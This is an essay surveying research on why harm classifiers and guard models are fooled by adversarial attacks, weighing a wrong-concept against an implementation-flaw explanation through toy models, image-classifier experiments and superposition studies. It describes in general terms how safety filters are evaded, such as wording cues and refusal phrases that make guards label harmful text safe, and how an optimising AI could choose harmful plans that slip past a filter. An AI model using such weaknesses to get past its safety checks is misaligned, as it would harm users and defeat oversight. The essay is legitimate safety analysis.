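# Whether adversarial attacks on harm classifiers reveal a wrong concept or an exploitable implementation

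## Two explanations of a fooled harm classifier

A harm classifier is a learned system that labels a text, a request or an answer as harmful or harmless. Companies that run chatbots use harm classifiers as filters. One may check what the user types, and another what the chatbot is about to send back. Many current classifiers are themselves language models, and a language model that classifies harm for another model is called a guard model. Researchers have so far fooled every harm classifier they have tested, often by editing a text without changing the harmful part.

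A harm classifier might be fooled for two broad reasons. It may have learned roughly what people mean by harm but have flaws in how it applies that concept to a text. Or it may have learned a different concept, which agrees with the human one on ordinary text but differs from it on other text. The two explanations call for different repairs and give different reasons to trust or distrust anything that relies on the classifier.

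### From labelled examples to a verdict

Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes how one family of guard models was built. The developers first wrote a policy with nine categories of unsafe content, from violence to copyright violation. Then they gathered more than 1.19 million examples, some annotated by people and some generated by language models. Where labels were missing, several Qwen models voted on them. On a sample labelled by people, the votes reached an F1 score above 0.9 (F1 combines missed harms and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). Finally, the developers used supervised fine-tuning, adjusting an existing language model's weights to bring its verdicts closer to the labels. Other guard models were trained on far fewer examples. A table in *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for safety evaluation, lists known training sets ranging from 10,500 examples for ShieldGemma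 to 1.19 million for Qwen3Guard.

So training supplies mostly verdicts, and the classifier has to generalise from them. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) says that a traditional classifier "never actually sees the safety policy" and has to infer it from what the unsafe examples have in common. Gpt-oss-safeguard instead reads a policy at the moment of classification and reasons about how it applies, but OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform it. Even when the prompt includes a policy, the mix of training examples can affect where a model draws the boundary. Qwen3Guard's prompt includes one, yet in preliminary experiments, when Qwen Team doubled the share of safe examples in training, the model began to pass borderline texts that it had flagged before.

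People do not fully agree on the labels either. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) asked three annotators to judge each of 1,725 pairs of prompt and response. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is unanimity, their agreement was 0.55 on whether the prompt was harmful and 0.50 on whether the response was. The human concept of harm therefore has many borderline cases, and a classifier's verdict on one of them is weak evidence for either explanation. Attacks are more informative when they start from a text that nearly everyone would call harmful and get the classifier to let it through.

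### Refusing is not the same as classifying

Developers also train the chatbot itself to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets it to help with them anyway. A refusal does not establish that the chatbot classified the request as harmful, nor does a successful jailbreak establish that it classified the request as harmless.

Rao and colleagues treat harm in the prompt, harm in the response and refusal as three separate things to detect. Their example is a user who asks how to kill a Python process (a running program). The chatbot may refuse or answer, and the response is harmless either way. A harmful prompt can also get a safe response. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) covers 41,944 pairs of prompt and response from seven models, and at least 93% of the responses to prompts labeled malicious were safe. Only 8.5% of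 the prompts drew a harmful response from any model. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found harmfulness and refusal along distinct directions in a language model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text.

### Why weak spots exist at all

An adversarial example is an input that someone has made or chosen so that a classifier will misclassify it. The blog post *Ironing Out the Squiggles* explains the usual method for images. Training calculates which way to adjust each of the classifier's weights to reduce its error. The same calculation, applied to an image's pixels instead of the weights, shows which way to adjust each pixel to increase the error. A change too small for a person to notice can be enough to fool the classifier.

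Part of the reason is that the training examples cover very few of the possible inputs. They come from a training distribution, meaning the kinds of input the developers collected and the proportions of each. Realistic inputs are only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, since nearly every random arrangement of pixels is static and nearly every random string of characters is gibberish. The small region where realistic data lie is called the data manifold. Freiesleben (2023) makes the point formally in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*. Training moves a network towards the best possible predictor, but that predictor has fixed values only where data occur with positive probability. Everywhere else, all values are equally good, and the network has to extrapolate.

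A common defence is adversarial training, in which developers find inputs the model gets wrong and train it on them with correct labels. For images, they typically look for the change to each training picture that most increases the model's error, within a fixed size limit, and train the model to minimise its error on the changed pictures. To find out what a model has learned, researchers use probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the model's activations to read out one kind of information, such as whether the text is harmful.

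### The two readings, and an older distinction

A system's learned concept is the rule it acquired in training for sorting inputs, including inputs unlike the training data. The implementation is the machinery that applies this rule to a particular input and turns the result into a verdict or an action. A successful attack could show that the learned concept differs from the human one (the concept reading) or that there is a flaw in how the system applies a roughly correct concept (the implementation reading).

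Linguists have long made a similar distinction. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, Chomsky (1965) separated competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of the language in concrete situations. Memory limits, distraction and error impair performance. People who know English well make false starts and change plan in mid-sentence, and nobody concludes from this that they have the wrong grammar.

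Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applied the distinction between competence and performance to machine vision, including adversarial examples. A strange failure can come from a lack of competence or from a limit on performance, and it takes further experiments to find out which. Infants drop their toys as if they did not know that things fall. But they stared longer when psychologists showed them objects floating without support, so they had the knowledge and lacked the motor control. Chimpanzees that grow up near English speakers do not learn to speak, which might only mean that they have the wrong vocal tract. But when researchers taught one chimpanzee sign language, it still never acquired the syntax. Some image networks look more like the chimpanzee. They learn to tell whether one shape encloses another but stay at or near chance on whether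 two shapes are the same, and no limit on their inputs or outputs seems to explain it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar warning about language models, that passing or failing a single test does not show whether a model has a capacity.

In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) offer definitions that avoid the problems of talking about what a classifier "knows". Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches some standard of success. Competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. When a system fails, they suggest finding the part that caused the failure and asking whether the same part explains the system's successes in normal circumstances. If it does not, the failure provides little evidence about competence.

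### Three toy classifiers

Let h stand for whether a text really is harmful, with +1 for harmful and −1 for harmless. Each text also has a wording cue c, which in ordinary data always equals h. And there is an irrelevant signal g, some oddity of formatting perhaps, which in ordinary data is always 0 because nobody writes that way. Now take three systems:

- System A flags a text when h − 2g is above 0.
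- System B flags a text when c is above 0.
- System C flags a text when h + 2c is above 0.

All three classify ordinary texts perfectly. On these texts g is 0, so A's score is h, and B's score is c, which equals h. C's score is 3 for every harmful text and −3 for every harmless one. We therefore can't tell the three apart by testing them on ordinary texts, however many we use.

An attacker then submits a harmful text, so h is 1. The text passes A if the attacker sets g to 1, because the score becomes 1 − 2 = −1. It passes B if the attacker changes the wording so that c becomes −1. The same change works on C, where the score is again 1 − 2 = −1.

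A illustrates the implementation reading, because it has the right quantity but something irrelevant interferes. B illustrates the concept reading, because nothing in B has to do with harm. Millière and Rathkopf's question distinguishes the two, because the −2g term contributes nothing to A's normal successes, whereas the cue in B causes both its successes and its failures.

Systems like B exist. *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes how BERT, an earlier language model, relied partly on word overlap when judging whether one sentence follows from another. If the first sentence contained all the words of the second, BERT took that as a sign that the second followed. By this rule, "the dog bit the man" follows from "the man bit the dog". Developers of guard models are aware of the danger. Qwen Team paired unsafe prompts with safe ones of the same form, such as a request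 about making a bomb with one about making a cake, so that the model would not learn to treat the word "make" as unsafe. But such precautions cover only the cues that somebody thinks of, and Feng and colleagues found a real c in two widely used training sets for guard models.

### Four tests

Nobody can read a real classifier's formula directly, so telling A from B requires experiments. The toy systems suggest four.

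A and C both contain h, the right answer, and B does not. A probe is the natural way to look for h inside a system, but it has to be tested on attacked texts, where h and c differ. On ordinary data c equals h, so a probe that learned from ordinary data would seem to find h inside B with perfect accuracy when it had really found c. Freiesleben gives the same warning with basketballs: if they are the only orange things in the data, a probe for basketballs may be a probe for orange. Freiesleben also holds that a part of a model represents a concept only if it is active when the concept applies and removing or altering it disturbs the predictions that depend on the concept. Deleting h from A makes every ordinary text score 0, so A flags none of them, but deleting h from C changes no ordinary verdict, because 2c is still there.

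The exploited patterns also differ in whether they predict the label in ordinary data. The cue c predicts it perfectly, while the signal g is constant and so predicts nothing. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "non-robust features" for image patterns like c, which are highly predictive but easy to reverse with a small change to the input. Sensitivity to g is more like an accident, but a classifier that relies on a predictive pattern has learned something that holds in its training examples, so the problem is in what those examples have in common.

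Accidents should differ from one model to the next, so the transfer test checks whether the attack also fools models that other people trained separately. Suppose another team trains a classifier on similar data, with the score ah + bc + wg. Because g is 0 in every example, training leaves w at its random starting value. The attack on A fools the new model only if w happens to be strongly negative there too. The cue c, by contrast, equals h throughout the training data, so only the sum a + b affects the verdicts there, and training pushes both weights up together. An attack through c succeeds whenever b is at least as large as a. That is not guaranteed, but a surface cue is probably easier to compute than harm itself, which favours b.

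*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) similarly distinguishes adversarial samples that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of one particular set of weights. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* uses an analogy to programming, arguing that hastily written programs are unlikely to contain the same bug if they were written separately. A commenter on the post objected that separate solutions to coding puzzles often do share bugs. The objection has some force for guard models, because *TRACE* lists several that started from one of Meta's Llama models. Two guards that started from the same model could inherit the same bug, so the transfer test needs models with separate origins.

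The remaining test is how widely a single repair works. Retraining A on a few harmful texts with g at 1 raises the weight on g from −2. If the weight reaches 0, attacks through g stop working on every kind of harmful text, because h was already right. If it stops at −0.5, the attacks used in the retraining fail, but an attacker who sets g to 3 still gets through (1 − 1.5 = −0.5), so the test has to include attacks that the repair did not cover. Without c, B has no rule left and must learn a new one. If the data contain another cue that correlates with harm, B may well learn that cue, and attackers will then exploit it. C is easy to repair, because deleting 2c leaves h.

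| Test | A: h − 2g | B: c | C: h + 2c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the right answer somewhere inside? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Does the exploited pattern predict ordinary labels? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does the attack fool separately trained models? | Only by chance | Often | Often |
| Does one repair close the whole class of attacks? | Yes | No | Yes |

### The case that fits neither reading

Two of the answers for C favour the implementation reading and two favour the concept reading. C also resembles a case found in trained networks. Millière and Rathkopf describe experiments on small transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. The networks had formed a general method for the task, but answers memorised in training interfered with it and worsened their results on new sums until a later phase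 of training removed those answers. Millière and Rathkopf call this mechanistic interference and treat the competence as present throughout. Their own question has no clear answer for C, because the 2c term causes the failures but also supplies two thirds of the score behind every ordinary success.

A defender of the concept reading can say that C learned the rule "h + 2c above 0", which is not the human rule. A defender of the implementation reading can say that C has a working harm detector but weighs its result badly against something else. Both descriptions are accurate, and no further experiment on C would favour one over the other. The two readings therefore don't exhaust the possibilities, and it is more useful to say specifically that C detects harm but a cue outweighs it. This is hard to see from verdicts alone, because B and C give identical ones on every text where c is +1 or −1.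 They differ only on texts without the cue (c = 0), where C sorts correctly by h and B flags nothing.

Some would reject the distinction for machines. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) quotes the linguist Katzir, who holds that the behaviour of language models directly reflects their competence and that "when they fail it is their competence that is at fault". On this view A's rule is "h − 2g above 0", and any successful attack shows a wrong concept. One can define the words that way, but then A and B get the same diagnosis, although A needs one weight corrected and B needs to learn what harm is. There is also some evidence that the distinction applies to language models. *Prompting is not a substitute* identifies competence with the probabilities a model assigns to strings of words, and performance with its responses to prompts.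 Hu and Frank, whose results Millière and Rathkopf report, compared two such measures of grammatical ability in the same models and got different results, often better ones from the probabilities.

### What depends on the diagnosis

For an ordinary content filter, the diagnosis mainly tells developers what to fix. It matters more when someone wants a capable AI system to pursue a task while avoiding catastrophe, as defined by a learned concept of harm. Such a system compares a great many plans, including plans unlike anything in the training data, and chooses one that scores well. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* warns about this use because a function that is right almost all the time on natural inputs is not safe once it drives an enormous search for unnatural ones.

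If one of the toy systems is used this way, the AI discards every plan the classifier flags and takes the most effective plan among the rest. A very effective harmful plan with g at 1, or c at −1, would pass the filter and could be chosen without any human attacker. If the filter is A, engineers could in principle fix this by making the AI act only on the quantity in A that tracks harm. B contains no such quantity, so an AI filtered by B only avoids a turn of phrase. If the filter is C, a fix depends on whether engineers can find h and make it determine the classifier's output before the AI starts searching for plans.

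## Image classifiers that learn from patterns people cannot see

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made the best-known adversarial example by adding a tiny, calculated change to every pixel in a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, an image network, labelled the original a panda with 60% confidence and the altered picture a gibbon with 99% confidence, according to KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*. Each pixel changed by about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record, and a person sees the same panda in both pictures.

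Goodfellow and colleagues took a view close to the concept reading. They argued that even classifiers with excellent test results have not learned the concepts that determine the right labels. They compared such a classifier to a "Potemkin village", a row of false fronts that looks convincing from the road. The classifier works on naturally occurring images but fails on ones that would hardly ever occur naturally.

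Goodfellow and colleagues' account of the attack fits either a wrong concept or an exploitable implementation. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker can raise every value that has a positive weight and lower every value that has a negative one, so that every change raises the score. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values. If the weights average 0.01 in size and each value changes by 0.007, a single change moves the score by only 0.00007, but together they move it by about 10. In their test on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, this kind of attack raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

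They argued that deep networks behave linearly enough to fail in the same way. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later found evidence against this, because the networks it examined were less linear in the direction of an attack than in random directions. In any case, the arithmetic does not explain why the weights have their values. The weights might be meaningless leftovers of training, like the weight on the signal g in system A, or they might respond to something that predicts the label.

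### Useful features that a small change can reverse

Ilyas and colleagues argue that much of what attackers exploit predicts the label. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. One example is a measure of how furry the picture looks. Suppose there are two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1.

- A feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) over the data is above 0, so that f tends to have the same sign as the label.
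- It is robustly useful if that average stays above 0 even when an attacker changes every image, within a fixed limit, to make y·f(x) as low as possible.
- It is useful but non-robust if the average is above 0 on ordinary images and below 0 on attacked ones.

Ordinary training rewards a classifier for using any useful feature, robust or not. People consider ears and a tail the natural evidence for a cat, but a faint texture that predicts the label equally well reduces the training error just as much.

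Ilyas and colleagues analysed the effect mathematically for points drawn from two Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions. Suppose each "image" consists of two measurements, x₁ and x₂, which average 1 and 0.1 in class +1, and −1 and −0.1 in class −1. Within each class, x₁ has a variance of 1 and x₂ has a variance of only 0.0025. The most accurate rule weights each measurement by its class +1 mean divided by its variance, which gives 1/1 = 1 for x₁ and 0.1/0.0025 = 40 for x₂. The classifier therefore outputs +1 whenever x₁ + 40x₂ is above 0.

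A typical member of class +1 scores 1 + 40 × 0.1 = 5. If an attacker lowers its second measurement by 0.2, to −0.1, the score becomes 1 − 4 = −3 and the predicted class changes. Yet the attacker has moved the point only about a tenth of the distance between the centres of the two classes, which lie about 2 apart.

Under the definitions, the second measurement is more useful because its average agreement with the label is 0.89, compared with 0.71 for the first. But an attacker who can move each point by 0.2 can lower the second measurement's agreement to −0.89, and the first's only to 0.57. A classifier that ignored the second measurement would be right 84% of the time on ordinary points. The best rule is right 98.7% of the time on those points, but only about 9% of the time when the attacker shifts every point's second measurement by 0.2 in the wrong direction.

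This classifier has found the best possible rule for its data, so the flipped verdict is not a malfunction. We call it a mistake only because we judge the change to be small. A change of 0.2 is small by ordinary distance, but it is four standard deviations of the second measurement. Ilyas and colleagues prove that in the Gaussian model, vulnerability comes from exactly this mismatch between two ways of measuring distance. The classifier also resembles system C. If people can perceive only the first measurement, the evidence they would recognise contributes 1 to the score, and the part they can't see contributes 4.

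Adversarial training makes this classifier behave as if its measurements were noisier than they are. The exact formula is complicated, but adding 0.1 to both variances illustrates the effect. The weights change from 1 and 40 to 0.91 and 0.98. Accuracy drops to about 87% on ordinary points but rises from 9% to about 81% after the 0.2 shift. The labels alone gave no reason to prefer this rule, so someone had to specify that a shift of 0.2 should not matter.

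Results from such simple models don't always carry over to photographs. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) found that on Gaussian data a classifier can reach perfect test accuracy even after training against an arbitrarily strong attacker. This does not happen with photographs. The main evidence for non-robust features is therefore an experiment on photographs.

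### Training on pictures that look mislabelled

Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They altered each training picture slightly until a normally trained network assigned it to a different class, then changed its label to that class. To a person, the whole training set seems mislabelled, because a picture that still looks like a dog might be labelled "frog". They trained a new network on only these pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

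When the new classes were chosen at random, the new network classified 63.3% of the test photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. When they were chosen by a fixed rule, which might relabel every dog as a frog and every frog as a horse, it classified 43.7% correctly. On a subset of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, the figures were 87.9% for random classes and 64.4% for the fixed rule, compared with 96.6% after normal training.

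Accuracy is lower with fixed targets, but it is stronger evidence that the network learned from patterns people cannot see. In that training set, the label never matches what a person sees. Every picture that looks like a dog, for example, is labelled "frog". A network that learned from the visible content would call the dogs in the test set frogs and score close to zero. To classify a dog correctly, the network must have learned some other pattern from the altered pictures labelled "dog", one that real photographs of dogs also contain.

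The toy classifiers from the previous section lead to the same prediction. An attack on system A changes only g, which is always 0 in ordinary data. A new classifier trained on the relabelled attacks could learn to predict the label from g, which doesn't help on ordinary texts, or it could learn to label harmful texts harmless, which is wrong every time. An attack on B changes c, and a new classifier that learns to follow c will be right on every ordinary text. So if training on relabelled attacks produces a classifier that works on ordinary data, the attacks must have changed something like c.

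This favours the concept reading. In Millière and Rathkopf's terms, the cause of the failures also explains some of the normal successes, because the patterns that the attack altered are good enough to classify ordinary photographs. The experiment does not show that a normally trained network uses only these patterns. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, adversarially trained networks, which can rely much less on such patterns, still classify 87.8% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, so the pictures contain plenty of robust evidence. A normal network is probably closer to C than to B, because both visible and invisible evidence contribute to its score.

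Ilyas and colleagues also used non-robust features to explain why one attack often fools many networks. They trained five network designs on the relabelled pictures. Attacks on the original network most often fooled the designs that learned most from these pictures. This result fits the reasoning behind the transfer test.

If networks rely on these patterns, the patterns should sometimes cause errors without any attacker, just as a wording cue will sometimes appear in a harmless text. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test photographs on which adversarially trained networks do better than standard ones, and traces the errors to non-robust features. The patterns also occur outside the usual collections of animals and vehicles. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) found them in medical data.

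### Attacks from which nothing can be learned

The online journal Distill published a set of replies to Ilyas and colleagues in August 2019. One of them, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019), showed that other attacks behave like the attack on A. Nakkiran searched for image changes that fool one network while ten others, trained the same way from different random starting points, still give the right answer. These changes fooled the target network 98.6% of the time, but only 0.8% of them fooled a newly trained network, compared with 52.1% of changes made with the standard method.

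Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with fixed targets. The network trained on images from standard attacks classified 23.7% of the ordinary test photographs correctly, while the network trained on images from the special attacks classified 2.5% correctly. For 75.9% of the test photographs, the second network gave the class that the relabelling rule would assign, so it had learned, for example, to recognise dogs by their visible features and call them frogs. This result is expected if the special attacks altered nothing that predicts the label, and it supports the implementation reading for these attacks.

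Memorising wrong labels can also create such flaws. Nakkiran made a set of images that were entirely black or entirely white apart from slight noise, and gave 10% of them the wrong label. A simple rule separates the two kinds perfectly and tolerates changes of up to 0.9 on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. A network trained on 10,000 of these images learned a robust rule after one pass through the data. But when training continued until the network also reproduced the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 was enough to flip its answer on almost any test image. Memorised answers interfered with modular addition in a similar way in the experiments Millière and Rathkopf describe. Harm classifiers may be prone to this too, because human annotators often disagree about harm, and a guard model trained until it matches every label will have to memorise some that are close to arbitrary.

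Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied that they had never meant to claim that adversarial examples cannot be bugs. They claimed that fixing the bugs will not remove the vulnerability, because attackers can still use the features. They added that Nakkiran's attacks do not transfer and that a new network trained on them learns nothing useful, which strengthens the link between transfer and predictive features. Both points seem right. Nakkiran showed that bugs of this kind exist, but needed a special search to find them, and the standard attack mostly found something else.

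### Doubts about the relabelling experiment

Other replies questioned whether the new networks had learned from non-robust features. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that some visible evidence had leaked into the altered pictures. An attack that pushes a picture of a dog towards "frog" may make it slightly more frog-like in ways that count as robust. When the labels are random, the rest of the visible content doesn't help predict them, so a network can learn from even a faint hint of this kind. Goh trained a linear classifier on only ten robust features. With random targets it reached 23.5% on the test photographs, so leakage could account for a good part of the 63.3%, and possibly more than this simple test detected. With fixed targets it reached 6.81%, which is below chance. Goh therefore found no leakage there, which makes the 43.7% better evidence that networks can learn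 from non-robust features.

Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, also found a gap in the definitions. A mixture of a robust, useful feature and a non-robust, useless one can count as useful and non-robust. System A's score, h − 2g, is an example. It would meet the formal definition of a useful, non-robust feature, although g, the part the attacker uses, predicts nothing. So an attack that reverses a feature meeting the definition is not enough to establish the concept reading. Ilyas and colleagues accepted the point and replied that their experiment is stricter than their definition, because a network trained on relabelled attacks on such a mixture would learn the wrong answers.

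*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that the alterations are unnecessary. Wallace trained a network briefly, collected the 18,768 training pictures that it misclassified, and labelled them with the network's wrong outputs. A new network trained only on these unaltered, mislabelled pictures reached 49.7% accuracy on the test set. Wallace concluded that the relabelling experiment is a form of distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another from its outputs. This works even when the labels are nonsensical, since a network trained on pictures of clothes labelled by a digit classifier recognised 91% of handwritten digits.

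This is a serious alternative explanation, because a network that copies another may copy all of its features, including the visible ones. Ilyas and colleagues answered by pointing to Nakkiran's attacks. The labels in the training set built with those attacks also match the original network's classifications, yet the new network learned nothing useful about ordinary photographs. Matching labels are therefore not enough to explain what a new network learns, and it also matters what the attack changed in the images.

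The most direct denial came four years later in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which argued that a real feature should be useful whatever the method of learning. Ilyas and colleagues had tested only supervised learning, in which a network learns from labels. Li and colleagues made one set of pictures containing robust features and another containing non-robust ones, and trained networks on each set by three methods that don't use labels, such as filling in hidden parts of a picture. They then tested how well a simple classifier could sort photographs using what each network had learned, and divided the score by the one the same method achieved with normal pictures. On CIFAR-10, this ratio was at least 0.791 for robust features with every method, including supervised learning, but as low as 0.307 for non-robust features. Attacks also transferred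 well between network designs trained with labels, but poorly between methods of learning.

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts, tied to one way of learning. The concept reading describes a classifier that has learned a shortcut, such as System B's wording cue, so this conclusion does not support the implementation reading. The results do weaken the idea that any good learner would find these patterns in the photographs, because the training method has a large influence on which patterns a network uses.

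Li and colleagues also raised a problem with a different experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, who had produced a cleaned set of pictures designed to contain mainly robust features. Ilyas and colleagues reported that normal training on these pictures gave a fairly robust network, but much of this robustness disappears under stronger attacks. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, one attack reduced a network trained on cleaned pictures to 2.0% accuracy, while an adversarially trained network kept 61.6%. The paper attributes this to the network having learned non-robust features again from the cleaned pictures. As with system B, removing one predictive cue left others that the network could learn.

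### Features that get in each other's way

More recently, researchers have looked for the cause in how networks store information. Here a feature is something the network represents internally, usually as a direction in its activations. A layer with 500 dimensions has room for only 500 directions at right angles to one another, but it can represent many more features if their directions overlap. Researchers call this superposition. It causes interference, meaning that activating one feature also slightly activates those that overlap with it. This does little harm in normal use because only a few features are active at a time.

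An attacker can make the interference between features add up. Suppose a "gibbon" feature overlaps with 100 unrelated features by 0.05 each. If the attacker activates each unrelated feature by 0.1, each adds only 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 to "gibbon", but together they add 0.5. Goodfellow's many small pixel changes add up in the same way.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this with small networks that compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstructed them. When they changed the data so that the networks used more superposition, the networks became easier to attack. When they made the networks more robust through adversarial training, superposition decreased. In ResNet18, a standard image network, attacked images activated up to 2.8 times as many features in the last layer as normal images did, and robust versions of the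 network showed indirect signs of less superposition. But nobody can directly change the superposition in a real network, so they could not show that it causes the vulnerability there.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest case for the implementation reading. The paper's networks received evidence for several classes and had to name the class with the most. Because the right answer was the class with the largest sum, the experimenters could recalculate it after every attack and be sure that a changed verdict was a mistake. Networks with fewer dimensions than classes were right more than 95% of the time but were still vulnerable to attack. When the number of dimensions equalled the number of classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. The task and the meaning of the labels were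 the same in both cases, so the vulnerability came from having too few dimensions.

These experiments also complicate the transfer test, because they show that an attack can transfer when several networks share the same storage problem. When the features in the data were uncorrelated, the flaws caused by cramped storage differed from network to network, as one would expect, and only 5% of attacks transferred. But when the data had a strong pattern of correlations, separately trained networks arranged their features in nearly the same way, and 98% of attacks transferred. Transfer between guard models is therefore weaker evidence for the concept reading than it seemed, even when the models have separate origins.

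It is less clear how much of this applies to ordinary image classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues trained image networks on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the output. When this layer had 2 dimensions for the 10 classes, the overlaps between classes predicted an attack's side effects with a correlation of 0.89. For example, an attack that changed the predicted label from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". With 10 dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16, although attacks still succeeded. They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but is not necessary.

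Superposition might also explain the relabelling experiment. Gorton and Lewis suggest, but do not separately test, that attacks contain interfering combinations of useful parts of the network, so a new network can learn something useful from them. If so, the 43.7% would be weaker evidence that networks depend on patterns foreign to human judgement. Elimadi (2026) connects the two accounts differently in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, reporting that the features networks drop during adversarial training had more interference than those they keep. A feature may therefore be non-robust partly because of how the network stores it, in which case the same attack exploits both a predictive pattern and a flaw in the implementation.

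### How many attacks use features

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (January 2026) tries to measure how often attacks exploit each weakness. For each attacked network, the experimenters trained four more with the same design and data but different random starting points. They then measured how much the attack changed these four networks' average prediction. If the average changed about as much as it would between two real photographs of different classes, the attack had altered features that all the networks use. If the average hardly changed, the attack had exploited an "adversarial bug" in the attacked network.

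The table gives the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 networks that had less than a tenth of the effect of a real change of class. Pixel values run from 0 to 255.

| Largest change to a pixel value | Normal training | Sharpness-aware training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| 3 | 39.6% | 16.2% |
| 5 | 14.5% | 3.8% |
| 8 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

With normal training, most of the weakest successful attacks were bugs, but the network still classified 66.5% of the pictures correctly under weak attacks. When the attacker could change pixel values by 8, accuracy fell to 0.7% and almost none of the successful attacks were bugs. So the concept reading better explains most of the attacks that defeat the network almost completely.

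The two weaknesses also respond differently to defences. When the experimenters randomly flipped, cropped or recoloured the attacked pictures, the network went back to the right label for about 86% of attacks built to be bugs, but kept the wrong label for about 95% of standard attacks. Sharpness-aware training, which favours networks whose error stays low when their weights change slightly, removed many of the bugs, as the table shows, but did not make the features harder to alter. An attacker needed an average change of 0.38 to alter them with or without it, compared with 1.61 after adversarial training. A developer who saw the number of weak attacks fall might think the classifier was generally safer, when only one of its two problems had improved.

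The four comparison networks learned from the same data in the same way, so if they all stored their features in the same cramped arrangement, the measure would count an attack on that arrangement as a use of features. The 0.2% therefore shows that strong attacks rarely depend on the quirks of one network, but it does not show that all the remaining attacks exploit a wrong concept.

Someone attacking a text classifier usually has more freedom than these experiments allow, because they can change a text a great deal while still requesting the same harmful thing. If text classifiers behave like image classifiers in this respect, the attacks that matter most will tend to use patterns that predict the label, such as the refusal phrases that lead some guard models to label a text safe.

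## How people judge attacked inputs

If a classifier's learned concept differs from the human one, its verdicts on attacked inputs should differ from people's. Testing this requires human judgments of the attacked inputs. Everyone agrees that the altered panda is still a panda, but the altered picture is no longer a photograph of anything. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, point out that it is hard to say what the real class of such a picture is. Some tasks, such as deciding whether a number is prime, avoid this difficulty because the answer does not depend on anyone's opinion. For pictures, researchers usually assume that a small enough change doesn't change the class, so they count the original label as correct. That assumption fails for a noticeable share of attacks on the most robust networks.

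### Attacks on and off the data manifold

Data can determine the right label only for inputs on the data manifold, where realistic inputs lie. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, therefore measured where attacked images lie relative to that manifold.

They first built a dataset whose manifold they knew exactly, using the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, which a program shifted, slanted, scaled and rotated at random. For each attacked image, they searched for the program settings that produced the closest match. The match was almost always the original image, so the attack had moved nearly straight away from the manifold instead of along it towards another letter. No such program exists for real handwriting, so they approximated the manifold around each image by the flat surface that its 50 nearest neighbours span, and got the same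 result.

They also looked for errors on the manifold, the set of realistic images. For each class of handwritten characters, clothes or faces, they trained a network that turns ten numbers into a realistic image. The attack changed these numbers instead of the pixels. A network trained only on 8s should still produce an 8 after the change, so a different label from the classifier would be a mistake. These errors were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples, and they look like normal variation, such as an 8 without its tail or a pullover without its collar.

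More training data helped against only one of the two attacks. As Stutz and colleagues increased the training set from 250 images to 40,000, errors on the manifold became rarer along with ordinary test errors, while the usual attacks succeeded about as often as before. They conclude that errors on the manifold are failures of generalisation. Such an error is fairly direct evidence that the learned concept is wrong, because the classifier misclassifies an image that could occur in practice. More training examples of the same kind can correct the error.

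An altered pattern can still be meaningful after it leaves the manifold. In the Gaussian example from the previous section, the attacked point is about 400 times as likely in class −1 as in its original class. Stutz and colleagues count an error on the manifold only if the original class is still the most probable, so by their definition the classifier is right about this point.

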